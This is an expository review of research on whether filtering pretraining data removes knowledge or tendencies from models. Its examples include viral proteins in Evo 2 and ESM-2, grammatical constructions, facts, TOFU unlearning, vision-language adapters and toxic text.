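Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report two checks of the exclusion in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly, and its predictions about mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results.

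The second check uses experiments in which biologists make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each one works. The model's prediction for a variant is the probability it gives to the mutated sequence, on the theory that harmful changes are improbable because evolution has weeded them out. Researchers then calculate the correlation between the variants' ranking by measured performance and their ranking by the model's probability. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

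Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) repeated this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. The average rank correlation over 16 sets of measurements on human viruses was 0.034. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the measurements from the model's activations. On the 14 sets that were large enough, the probe's correlation was 0.159, about the same as that of the probabilities from an ESM-2 model trained on viruses. They concluded that Evo 2's activations already encode knowledge that its probabilities don't reflect.

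The increase from 0.034 to 0.159 can't all come from the model, because the probe learned from 5,600 measured mutations and the probabilities used none. As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model of similar shape not built to read DNA. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better, which puts the text model's score at about 0.104. So a probe on a model with no training in genomics reaches roughly two-thirds of the Evo 2 probe's score, and the remaining 0.055 or so might reflect what Evo 2 learned.

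The training and test mutations also came from the same proteins. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* (Vieira, Lin and Wilke, 2026) describes this kind of split as common in the field. The split makes the task easier, because some positions in a protein tolerate almost any change and others tolerate hardly any. One of the 14 sets covers all 19 possible changes at each of 498 positions. A random sample of 400 of these mutations would include mutations at more than half of the positions, so a probe could learn from its labels which positions are sensitive and apply that to the test mutations.

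Matching ESM-2 is also less impressive than it sounds. Vieira, Lin and Wilke found that predictions based on ESM-2's activations were systematically worse for viral proteins than for cellular ones, even though ESM-2 was trained on both. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe had labelled examples and ESM-2 did not. Finally, Wei and colleagues ignored the sign of each correlation, so ranking a set of mutations in reverse order would count as a success.

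The probe scored about the same on the original Evo 2 as on copies that the researchers had trained further on viral genomes. If the probe depended on viral knowledge encoded in the model, that training should have raised its score. The similar scores fit better with a probe that uses general properties of genes and proteins, which Evo 2 could learn from the organisms that remained in its data.

### Virulence from 37 examples

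For virulence, meaning how severe a disease a virus causes, Wei and colleagues used 369 measurements of how deadly different strains of influenza A are to mice. They fitted a probe to 37 of the measurements and tested it on the other 332. With the best layer of Evo 2, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.46. This was 77% higher than with the best layer of the text model, which implies a correlation of about 0.26 for the text model.

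With only 37 examples, the probe could memorise its training labels, so only its performance on the other strains counts as evidence, and those strains are related to the ones it trained on. Two strains with a recent common ancestor have nearly the same genome and often similar virulence. A probe can use this to predict virulence if similar genomes have similar activations, which they would in almost any network that processes DNA one letter at a time, including an untrained one. The text model is a poor control for this because it splits DNA into chunks of several letters, so one mutation can change how it groups the nearby letters.

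Wei and colleagues consider a related objection, that differences between parts of a genome can inflate scores when a model sorts single mutations into harmful and harmless. They reply that their task is instead to predict a continuous quantity for a whole genome. But relatedness helps just as much with continuous quantities, such as height, where one sibling's height is a fair guide to another's.

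The study also doesn't compare Evo 2 with an untrained or unfiltered version. An unfiltered model might score only slightly above 0.46, or far above it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model and measured virulence for one virus, and they describe the correlations for mutations as modest. Their results show that a probe can predict something about viruses from Evo 2's activations, but not how much the filter removed.

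### Telling viral proteins from cellular ones

ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, was also trained without viral sequences. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) compared it with 12 related models whose training data included some viruses. They averaged the activations over each protein and found the direction in which these averages varied most. In ESM3-open, this direction accounted for 67.3% of the variation, and a protein's position along it correlated strongly with how badly the model predicted its amino acids (rank correlation 0.935). Cellular proteins were at one end and random amino acid sequences at the other, with viral proteins in between.

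This looks like the marker of unfamiliarity that Rathi and Radford suspected in their medical models, but here it was measured directly. It is dominant partly because Bigot and colleagues included scrambled and random sequences, which are bound to differ from real proteins. They therefore repeated the analysis within single groups of real proteins, using a related model that had trained on viruses. The main direction still followed how hard the sequences were to predict, even within human viruses.

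How well these models predict a protein depends more on the kind of protein than on whether that particular protein was in the training data. Bigot and colleagues tested one of the virus-trained models on cellular proteins added to the database after the model's release. Its median perplexity on them was 5.3, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely amino acids, compared with 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral proteins. The model's training data included viruses, but cellular sequences outnumbered viral ones by about 119 to 1.

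A linear probe could also separate viral from cellular proteins in every model. Its AUROC was between 0.967 and 0.997 across the 13 models, including ESM3-open (guessing would get 0.5). A baseline that only counted pairs of neighbouring amino acids, without using a model, got 0.883. A classifier that used only prediction difficulty did worse than the probe, so the probe was detecting more than how unfamiliar a protein was to the model. The average AUROC stayed above 0.96 when Bigot and colleagues tested the probe on a family of viruses left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised the families it was trained on.

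Because ESM3-open can't have learned from viral examples what viral proteins have in common, it probably computes general properties of proteins, some of which differ between viral and cellular proteins. Viruses have compact genomes and high mutation rates, and their proteins often do several jobs, all of which could leave traces in the sequence. The probe would then learn from its labels which properties indicate a viral protein. This would explain how the probe succeeds even though, according to the model's developers, the filter made the model much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

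An untrained network would again be a useful control. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for genome models, reports that earlier studies found randomly initialised models did as well as trained ones. It attributes this to the earlier tasks being too easy, because training helped nearly every type of model on the benchmark's harder tasks. Separating viral from cellular proteins may also be too easy, since letter pairs alone are enough to do it fairly well.

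A more demanding task is to identify which kind of virus a sequence comes from. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBench*, trained small classifiers on the activations of 66 genome models to assign viruses to groups at five levels, from kingdom to family. They tested them on genera missing from the classifiers' training data, and separately on viruses discovered later. The scores are F1 in per cent, averaged so that rare groups count as much as common ones:

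| Model | Viruses in pretraining | New genera | Later discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 64.9 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 55.3 |
| Small network without pretraining | None | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Bacteriophages only | 58.5 | 51.3 |

AIDO.DNA did surprisingly well for a model with no viruses in its pretraining data. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned about them from viral remnants in host genomes. But a small network trained only on the labelled examples came within four points of it on new genera and within one point on viruses discovered later. Most of AIDO.DNA's score is therefore weak evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

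The remnants also don't explain AIDO.DNA's lead over the small network very well. Apart from retroviruses, few RNA viruses regularly leave copies in their hosts' DNA, yet on new genera the lead was about seven points for RNA viruses and ten for DNA viruses. Some of it probably comes from general features of genes. LucaVirus still clearly outperformed both, which suggests that training on viruses helps, although the models also differ in design and size.

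### ESM-2 with and without viruses

All these studies lack a pair of models that differ only in their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, supplies such pairs. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. Besides the unfiltered baselines, they trained models with four nested sets of proteins removed:

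| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The last filter addresses the overlap between labels and sequences by also removing any protein, from any organism, that matches a viral protein in at least 30% of its letters over most of its length. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues trained only the baseline and the models that use the two broadest filters.

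To examine the inside of the models, they used a probe that predicts contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that touch once the protein chain folds, even if they are far apart in the sequence. Models such as ESM-2 learn something about contacts from sequences alone. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so each helps to predict the other, and some attention heads learn to link the two positions. The probe takes a weighted sum of the strengths of these links, with one weight for each head, and estimates the probability that the two positions touch.

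The probe learned these weights from 20 proteins, none of them viral. Maiwald and colleagues then tested it on 1,403 viral proteins and an equal number of non-viral ones of similar length. This design tests what a model encodes about viruses much better than the Evo 2 probes do, because the probe couldn't learn anything about viruses from its labels. Its correct predictions about a viral protein must come from how the model processes that protein, together with rules that hold for proteins in general.

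For a protein of L amino acids, the score is the share of correct pairs among the L pairs that the probe ranks as most likely, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. The next table compares models trained without viral proteins with unfiltered baselines of the same size on three tests with viral proteins. The added loss is measured on predicting hidden letters.

| Parameters | Added loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact score |
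|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

The declines are real but moderate. For a protein of 300 amino acids, a drop of 2.80 points means about eight more wrong pairs out of 300. An added loss of 0.173 lowers the probability the model typically gives the right letter by about 16%. The change in mutation correlation at 150 million parameters could be due to chance, and the two smallest models showed almost no change in it.

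Removing viral proteins barely hurt the models' performance on non-viral ones. Loss stayed within 0.008 of the baseline at every model size, contact scores rose by 0.73 and 0.60 points at the two largest sizes, and mutation results were almost identical. Filtering separated viral from non-viral proteins more cleanly than it separated medicine from biology in the language models. Viral proteins made up less than 1% of the data, and these results also show that the models learned little from them that they needed for other proteins.

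The filter's effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation with the viral mutation measurements rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' correlation rose by 0.071. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement without training on any viral proteins, although the uncertainty is wide, from 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, they got 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement.

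Removing the relatives of viral proteins as well lowered the contact score further. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter lowered it by 3.60 points, compared with 1.70 for removing viral proteins alone. The model had apparently also learned about the folds of viral proteins from proteins that the database doesn't classify as viral.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Their significance tests compare many proteins on the same pair of models, so they can't rule out that one training run turned out better than another by chance. This matters most for the contact results, which changed by one or two points, a difference that could plausibly arise between two runs on the same data. However, the loss on hidden letters grew at every step up in size and the other tests moved in the same direction, which suggests the results aren't due to chance. The models also trained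 for less time than the original ESM-2, and the gap in viral loss was still widening when training stopped, so the results may understate the effect filtering would have over a full training run.

### One family accounts for most of the loss

The averages combine very different results for different viruses. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the mutation correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only for this family. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

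Retroviruses account for 6 of the 31 sets of viral measurements but slightly more than half of the total loss. Without them, the average loss would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124. Their share is even larger for hidden letters, at about 77.5% of the added loss among families with enough test sequences.

The choice of test proteins gives retroviruses too much weight in the average. Maiwald and colleagues wanted to study several groups of viruses, so they drew similar numbers of test proteins from each, even though some groups are much larger than others. Retroviruses therefore make up 18% of the viral test proteins but only 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed. A test set with the same mixture as the removed data would probably have shown a smaller average effect.

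The concentration seems to arise mainly because a filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family, with a loss of 1.05 at the largest size, compared with 1.64 for the next best family. Filtering also tended to worsen predictions more for families that the baseline predicted better. For influenza, the baseline gained so little from the viral data that there was little to remove. A small effect of filtering can therefore mean either that other data filled the gap or that the unfiltered model also learned little about the family.

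Retroviruses lose the most from filtering, even though they have more relatives in host genomes than any other viral family. Bigot and colleagues found that retroviral proteins were among the easiest viral proteins for their models to predict, which they attribute to related genes in animals and plants. Those genes may well make up for some of the missing viruses, since a filtered model can learn the general form of a retroviral enzyme from them. But the baseline also learned the details of particular retroviral proteins, which the filter removed from the training data.

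### What carries over from cells to viruses

The results for Evo 2 and ESM-2 are compatible if filtering affects two kinds of knowledge differently. One kind applies to nearly all proteins. For example, putting a water-loving amino acid into a protein's tightly packed core usually damages the protein, whether it comes from a virus or a yeast. A model can learn this from cellular proteins and apply it to viral ones. The other kind is specific to one family of viruses, such as which parts of their surface protein can change without stopping them from entering a cell, and a model can learn little about this from cellular proteins.

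Maiwald and colleagues' mutation results support the same conclusion. Some of the experiments measure stability (whether the altered protein still holds its shape), and others measure fitness, such as whether the virus can still multiply. In the two largest models, filtering worsened fitness predictions more than stability predictions. Stability depends mostly on physics that all proteins share, while fitness also depends on what the protein does for that particular virus.

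At 650 million parameters, the narrower filters, which removed the viral families that infect humans or eukaryotes, raised the loss mainly on those families and had little effect on the remaining viruses. The few retained families with larger changes had too few test sequences for reliable averages. If viruses had a lot in common that cells lack, removing some families would also have made the models worse at the others. The models' knowledge of viruses therefore seems to be mostly separate for each family rather than based on a shared concept of a virus. Further training on the removed sequences restored the models' performance on viral proteins.

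This division may also help explain the results of the Evo 2 mutation probe. Seven of its 14 sets of measurements come from influenza, where training on viruses made almost no difference to ESM-2. On those sets, a filtered model could match ESM-2 without knowing anything specific to influenza. Four more come from HIV, where training on viruses made a much larger difference. Evo 2 trained on the genomes of humans and other animals, which contain many remnants of old retroviruses, so it may have learned more about HIV than about other viruses. Wei and colleagues report only averages over all the sets, so their results can't show whether the probe did better on HIV.

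## Can a model rebuild a removed concept from what remains?

The protein models trained without viral data still learned something about viruses, because viral and cellular proteins follow many of the same rules. A language model can likewise make up for removed text by generalising from related examples. It can also combine hints scattered over many documents or read the missing facts in its prompt.

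### Removing constructions from Wikipedia

The best-controlled experiments on generalising from related examples come from linguistics. Sentences that contain a grammatical construction are direct evidence for it, while other sentences can provide indirect evidence. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from research on how children learn language.

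A grammatical construction is a convenient forget domain because software that analyses sentence structure can find nearly every example, and linguists already have good ideas about which other constructions are related to it.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) reports an experiment by Patil, Jumelet and colleagues on a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. They made 15 filtered versions of the corpus, each without one construction, and cut them all to the same number of sentences. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". They tested whether a model assigns that sentence a higher probability than "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets this wrong. But the filtered corpus still contains examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects, and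 phrases like "a sketch of lights" still occur as objects.

The researchers trained two types of network on each version, five times each. Transformers are the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs are an older type that reads text one word at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on the removed construction, in percentage points:

| Removed construction | Transformers | LSTMs |
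|---|---|---|
| Average over all the targeted tests | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | −7.9 | −23.2 |
| "Only" followed by a word like "ever" | −29.3 | −6.9 |

On average, the filtered Transformers still chose the right sentence 68.8% of the time and the filtered LSTMs 66.7%, where guessing gets 50%. But accuracy fell a lot on some constructions, and the two types of network had trouble with different ones. Whether a model can rebuild a construction therefore depends on the type of network as well as the data.

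Accuracy also understates the effect of filtering. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues found that filtering generally shrank the margin by which a model preferred the right sentence. A filtered model often passed the test only because the margin had been large in the model trained on the full data.

### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed all 2,448 examples of this construction that they found in a corpus of 100 million words, about one in every 4,700 utterances. They added other text from the corpus so that each model trained on the same number of tokens.

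To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing succeeds in (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of cases. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models that had never seen the construction got 47%:

(47 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) = 0.64

By this measure, other text was enough for nearly two-thirds of the full models' margin over guessing.

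Misra and Mahowald also replaced the construction with an ungrammatical one, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on that corpus scored 37% on the new pattern, ten points lower than the other models scored on the real construction without seeing any examples of it. The rest of English must therefore help models learn the real construction. Examples missed by the filter don't explain the result, because scores hardly changed when the researchers left 300 examples of an ungrammatical pattern in the corpus to imitate an imperfect filter.

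They then removed other constructions that might be related to the unseen one. In phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", English treats a plural amount as a single unit. Removing these as well made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the unseen construction, had almost no effect. Removing a lot of unrelated text did less damage than removing the examples that treat a plural amount as a single unit.

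Filtering out related constructions means removing much more text. The corpus had about 63,000 examples of plural amounts treated as single units, more than 25 times as many as of the construction itself. Removing these made much less difference when the construction itself stayed in the corpus, so the models relied on related constructions mainly when they had no direct examples.

These tests use only the models' outputs, but Jumelet also describes probes of LSTMs trained without any sentences containing words like "any" and "ever". English mostly restricts these words to sentences that stay true when a more specific term replaces a general one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", and "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is grammatical. "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply that she ate chocolate ones, and "Mary ate any cookies" is ungrammatical.

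The probes could still tell the two kinds of sentence apart in the filtered models. In a further test, the researchers removed words like "any" from only one kind of sentence and found that the models used this general distinction to judge whether the words could occur in that kind of sentence. So after a group of words was filtered out, the models still represented the property that governs the use of those words. They could learn it from negations and other sentences that the filter had kept.

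### When the related examples are not enough

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens and got a less optimistic result. They removed four constructions, and the filtered models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more scored at or below chance on three of them.

The clearest case is words like "anymore", which works in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%. The test has only 100 sentence pairs, so 54% is within one standard error of guessing. The evidence is weaker for a construction involving questions, because the full model scored only 58.7% and accuracy had little room to fall. The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", which the models still handled well. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect this is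 because their filter missed some examples.

The two studies tested different constructions. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed "ever" after "only" but kept it after "not", for example. Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions that seemed to depend on particular words or rare types of sentence, and tried to remove all acceptable uses of words like "anymore", which left fewer closely related uses to generalise from. Scale may matter too, since the loss from filtering tended to grow with the amount of training text, as it did for medicine. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once.

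Oba and colleagues got a negative result by adding invented words to the training data, instead of removing text, and testing what the models learned about them. As Sindlinger and colleagues describe the experiment, direct evidence might be "*w* loves herself", where *w* is the invented word, and indirect evidence might be "*w* helping the child loves herself". Both show that *w* goes with "herself". The models learned from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence.

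This is consistent with the result for "a beautiful five days", whose words all appear in other sentences. An invented word appears in only a few sentences, so the model has to learn from those whether it goes with "herself" or "himself". It apparently learned much less when those sentences had a different structure from the test sentences.

### What the indirect evidence looks like

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help before they could test them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for helpful sentences without deciding in advance what they should look like. They used the same 15 constructions and Wikipedia corpus as Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, and estimated each sentence's effect with influence functions:

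rise in grammar loss if the sentence is removed ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹g

Here N is the number of training sentences, g is the gradient of the model's loss on the sentence, and q is the gradient of its loss on the grammar test. H corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. Suppose we ignore H and q = (1, 2). A sentence with g = (2, 1) gets 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, so learning to predict it also helps with the grammar test. A sentence with g = (2, −1) gets 0, so learning to predict it makes no difference to the test.

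For each construction, new models were trained without the 60,000 most helpful sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. Their accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than that of models trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points.

The helpful sentences resembled the construction more in structure than in vocabulary. For the 11 constructions where the researchers could compare structure, the helpful sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. By a standard measure of word overlap, they were only 15–33% more similar to the test sentences than random sentences were. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with the test sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves".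 Both sentences have the same relation between subject and pronoun, but the helpful one lacks the clause in the middle that the filter checked for.

Sindlinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by inspecting the most influential sentences for their four constructions. Most of these sentences that lacked the construction still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". If medicine works similarly, a word list would miss much of the indirect evidence, because text can share medicine's patterns of reasoning without using its vocabulary.

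There are two reasons to be careful with the 12-point figure. Dai, Zhou and colleagues calculated influence in models trained on the full corpus, and a model that never saw the construction may rely on different sentences. The losses were also largest for constructions that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored only 55% before anything was removed. The models' preferences on these constructions may have been easy to change.

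### Identifying a city from its distances

Facts rarely have relatives of this kind, but a model might still infer a removed fact by combining several documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name, then asked the models which city it was.

Suppose one document puts the city 340 km from London, another 1,050 km from Madrid and a third 880 km from Berlin. Circles with those radii around London and Madrid cross at two points, Paris and a point in the sea off Plymouth. The distance from Berlin rules out the point at sea. No single document identifies the city, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would likely keep all three.

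Treutlein and colleagues found that a model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, even though it wrote out no reasoning and its prompt didn't include the distances. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could also state whether the coin was biased. But the ability was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

Identifying Paris from distances is also easier than rebuilding a filtered concept, because the models had learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to connect a new name to it. If a developer had filtered out all text about Paris, the distances would still give its location, but the model would know nothing else about the city. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can identify a familiar concept from hints than that they can learn about an unfamiliar one.

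### Facts that survive the removal of their sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues also removed facts from pretraining data, including a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. For each fact the full model had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded questions, usually among dozens of candidates.

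The full model had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts, and the filtered model lost 261 of them, or 40%. It also gained around 160 others, so accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. That small drop therefore doesn't show that models can rebuild most facts. The gains came partly because the filter had removed competing wrong answers. With "Warsaw" gone, for instance, the model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

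The filtered model still got about 60% of the full model's facts right, but it may not have inferred them. An article on Warsaw could contain the sentence "It is the capital of Poland", which might survive the filter because it names Poland but not Warsaw. A model can also do fairly well by favouring common names. Even for facts that only the full model had learned, 66% of the most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned just one of the two names in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. The models seem to rely heavily on which answers are common, and a filter aimed at sentences that state a fact leaves that information in the data.

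### TOFU's questions about invented authors

TOFU, a test for unlearning, was designed to make such guesses harder. It has questions and answers about fictional authors, with 20 pairs for each author. The largest forget set has 400 pairs about 20 authors. The retrained reference trains only on the other authors, so nothing in its training data gives the answers about these 20.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found that a reference model that had not seen the answers still gave away target information in 23.75% of its responses, compared with 98.25% for a model trained on data about every author. When the questions described an author without giving the name, the figures were 3.6% and 15.6%. In both cases, the reference model leaked about a quarter as often as the other model.

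An example from Kim and colleagues shows how this can happen. When asked how the author Elvin Mammadov was inspired by his home city of Baku, the reference model mentioned its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The answer in the forget set mentions rich culture, historical richness and bustling life. Almost anyone could have written something similar without having heard of Mammadov. Kim and colleagues attribute such answers to dataset-wide biases, which the model learned from the data on the other authors.

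I would be misleading to call this inference about Mammadov, since the question supplies the city and the other authors supply the style.

The judge, a language model, also counted loose matches as leaks. One way to measure the guesswork would be to compare the reference model's answers with the correct answers for a different invented author from the same city. If they matched about as often as they did for the original author, the model would be guessing from what such authors have in common.

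TOFU's result implies that in any test that uses a retrained reference, a score above zero doesn't show that the forget data leaked into training. An unlearned model that never gives a matching answer is suppressing guesses that a model never trained on that data would make.

### Zebras without paired examples

A model sometimes fails to rebuild a concept even when it seems to have all the parts. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe pictures. Developers often build these by connecting a separately trained image model and language model with an adapter, which turns the image model's activations into inputs for the language model. They train the adapter on captioned pictures.

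The researchers removed certain objects, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, from the captioned pictures only. The image model had learned to classify all these objects, and the language model could answer questions about them. The table shows how often the combined models detected the objects in new pictures:

| Model | Objects removed from the pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures to text, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
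| Writing captions, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Writing captions, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

When shown a zebra, the largest model described it as a "black and white striped giraffe". It recognized the stripes and named a roughly similar animal, but did not connect them with the word "zebra".

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with linear algebra. Let v be the image model's vector for a concept, w the language model's vector, and T a linear adapter. Suppose that for images, v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). If the adapter has learned horses and stripes correctly, then

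T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

This gives the right result only if w(zebra) is also the sum of w(horse) and w(stripes). When the two models relate concepts differently, an adapter that maps "horse" and "stripes" correctly can still map "zebra" incorrectly. The researchers found many such differences. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", every language model they tested ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every image model did so less than 45% of the time. More complex adapters helped the small captioning model only slightly, raising detection to at most 2.2%.

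The largest model's 21.5% could mean that scale helps, but some captioned examples may also have slipped through the filter. In an early run, the filter missed about 20 pairs that spelled "toothbrush" as two words, which made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the largest model's scores. So a few direct examples can teach a model to detect an object when a great deal of separate knowledge about pictures and words did not.

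### Supplying the facts in the prompt

If a fact is in the prompt, a model can read it there instead of rebuilding it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget domain. Each question was supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

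The filtered models and the baseline both did well when given the abstract, but general reading skill may have been enough for that. Questions that require combining the passage with background knowledge would better test whether the filtered models have the concepts. A model that doesn't know what an antibody is might correctly copy a sentence about one but fail to work out what follows from it.

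O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's activations on text from the forget domain. Models trained this way did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, so circuit breaking, unlike filtering, interferes with a model's ability to use information about the subject in its prompt.

A filtered model can still answer questions about a removed subject if someone gives it the right document. This can be a problem for the developer, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the person could also read the document without the model. It can also be an advantage, because a company that keeps its model's weights private could filter out a sensitive subject and then give trusted users a version with access to a database on that subject.

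### Rules and arbitrary facts

How well a model can rebuild a removed concept depends largely on how far the retained text narrows down the answer. If that text fits ten answers equally well, even a very large model can't be right more than one time in ten on average. Many facts are arbitrary in this sense. For example, a model trained without medical text can't work out which hormone people with type 1 diabetes inject unless some retained text reveals it. But it could learn from farming manuals that diseases spread faster among crowded animals, and apply that to a hospital ward, where the same rule holds.

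The models rebuilt grammatical constructions best when the words were familiar and similar constructions remained in the corpus. The zebra experiment shows that familiar parts aren't enough if the model represents the relations between them differently in pictures and in words. In a subject like virology, filtering should therefore work best on specific findings and names, and worst on principles that also apply elsewhere in biology.

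Tests of filtered models mostly cover specific findings. WMDP-Bio, for example, includes a question about which mutations appeared in a particular bird flu experiment. A model that scores no better than chance on such questions may still have learned many of the subject's general principles from the text the filter kept.

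## Can toxicity and other tendencies be filtered out like facts?

A filter can also target a behavioral tendency, such as insulting or deceiving people, but tendencies are harder than facts to separate from the rest of a corpus. A finding about bird flu may appear in a few dozen papers, among technical terms that a word list can catch. An insult, by contrast, can consist entirely of everyday words ("people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote"), and novels, court records and news reports often quote insults.

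O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the training data. They think filtering is more limited for tendencies, which don't depend on precise facts, and that a model may even need to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. They call this explanation speculative, and offer it to reconcile their own results on biology with less encouraging results on toxic text.

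Developers also want different things for dangerous facts and for toxicity. They want a model to have no knowledge of a dangerous virus, but they still need it to distinguish insults from compliments. Otherwise it can't be used to moderate a forum and may repeat an insult without recognising it.

### Recognising and writing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both abilities. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each document from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults and threats. The researchers removed everything above a threshold, or in one case removed the least toxic documents instead. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus:

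| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic writing but removed 39% of the corpus, and much of the tendency remained. When the prompt was toxic, the toxicity score fell only from 84.6 to 55.0.

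Most of the loss in recognition came from two sets of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. On the other two test sets, accuracy fell by less than two points. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before these tests, which may have made up for some of what the filter removed. Having less training text probably also hurt the strictly filtered model. But a smaller corpus can't explain the first row, where removing 8% of the text made the model better at recognising toxicity.

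They also found that toxic text often comes from sources developers value. In the Pile, another large corpus, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source, even though they also contained high-quality text. Removing the books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic writing by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity by 1.3%.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Better recognition might help a developer correct the model later. To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They used a fixed amount of C4 and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained two models for each mixture, with 4chan's share ranging from 0 to 25%.

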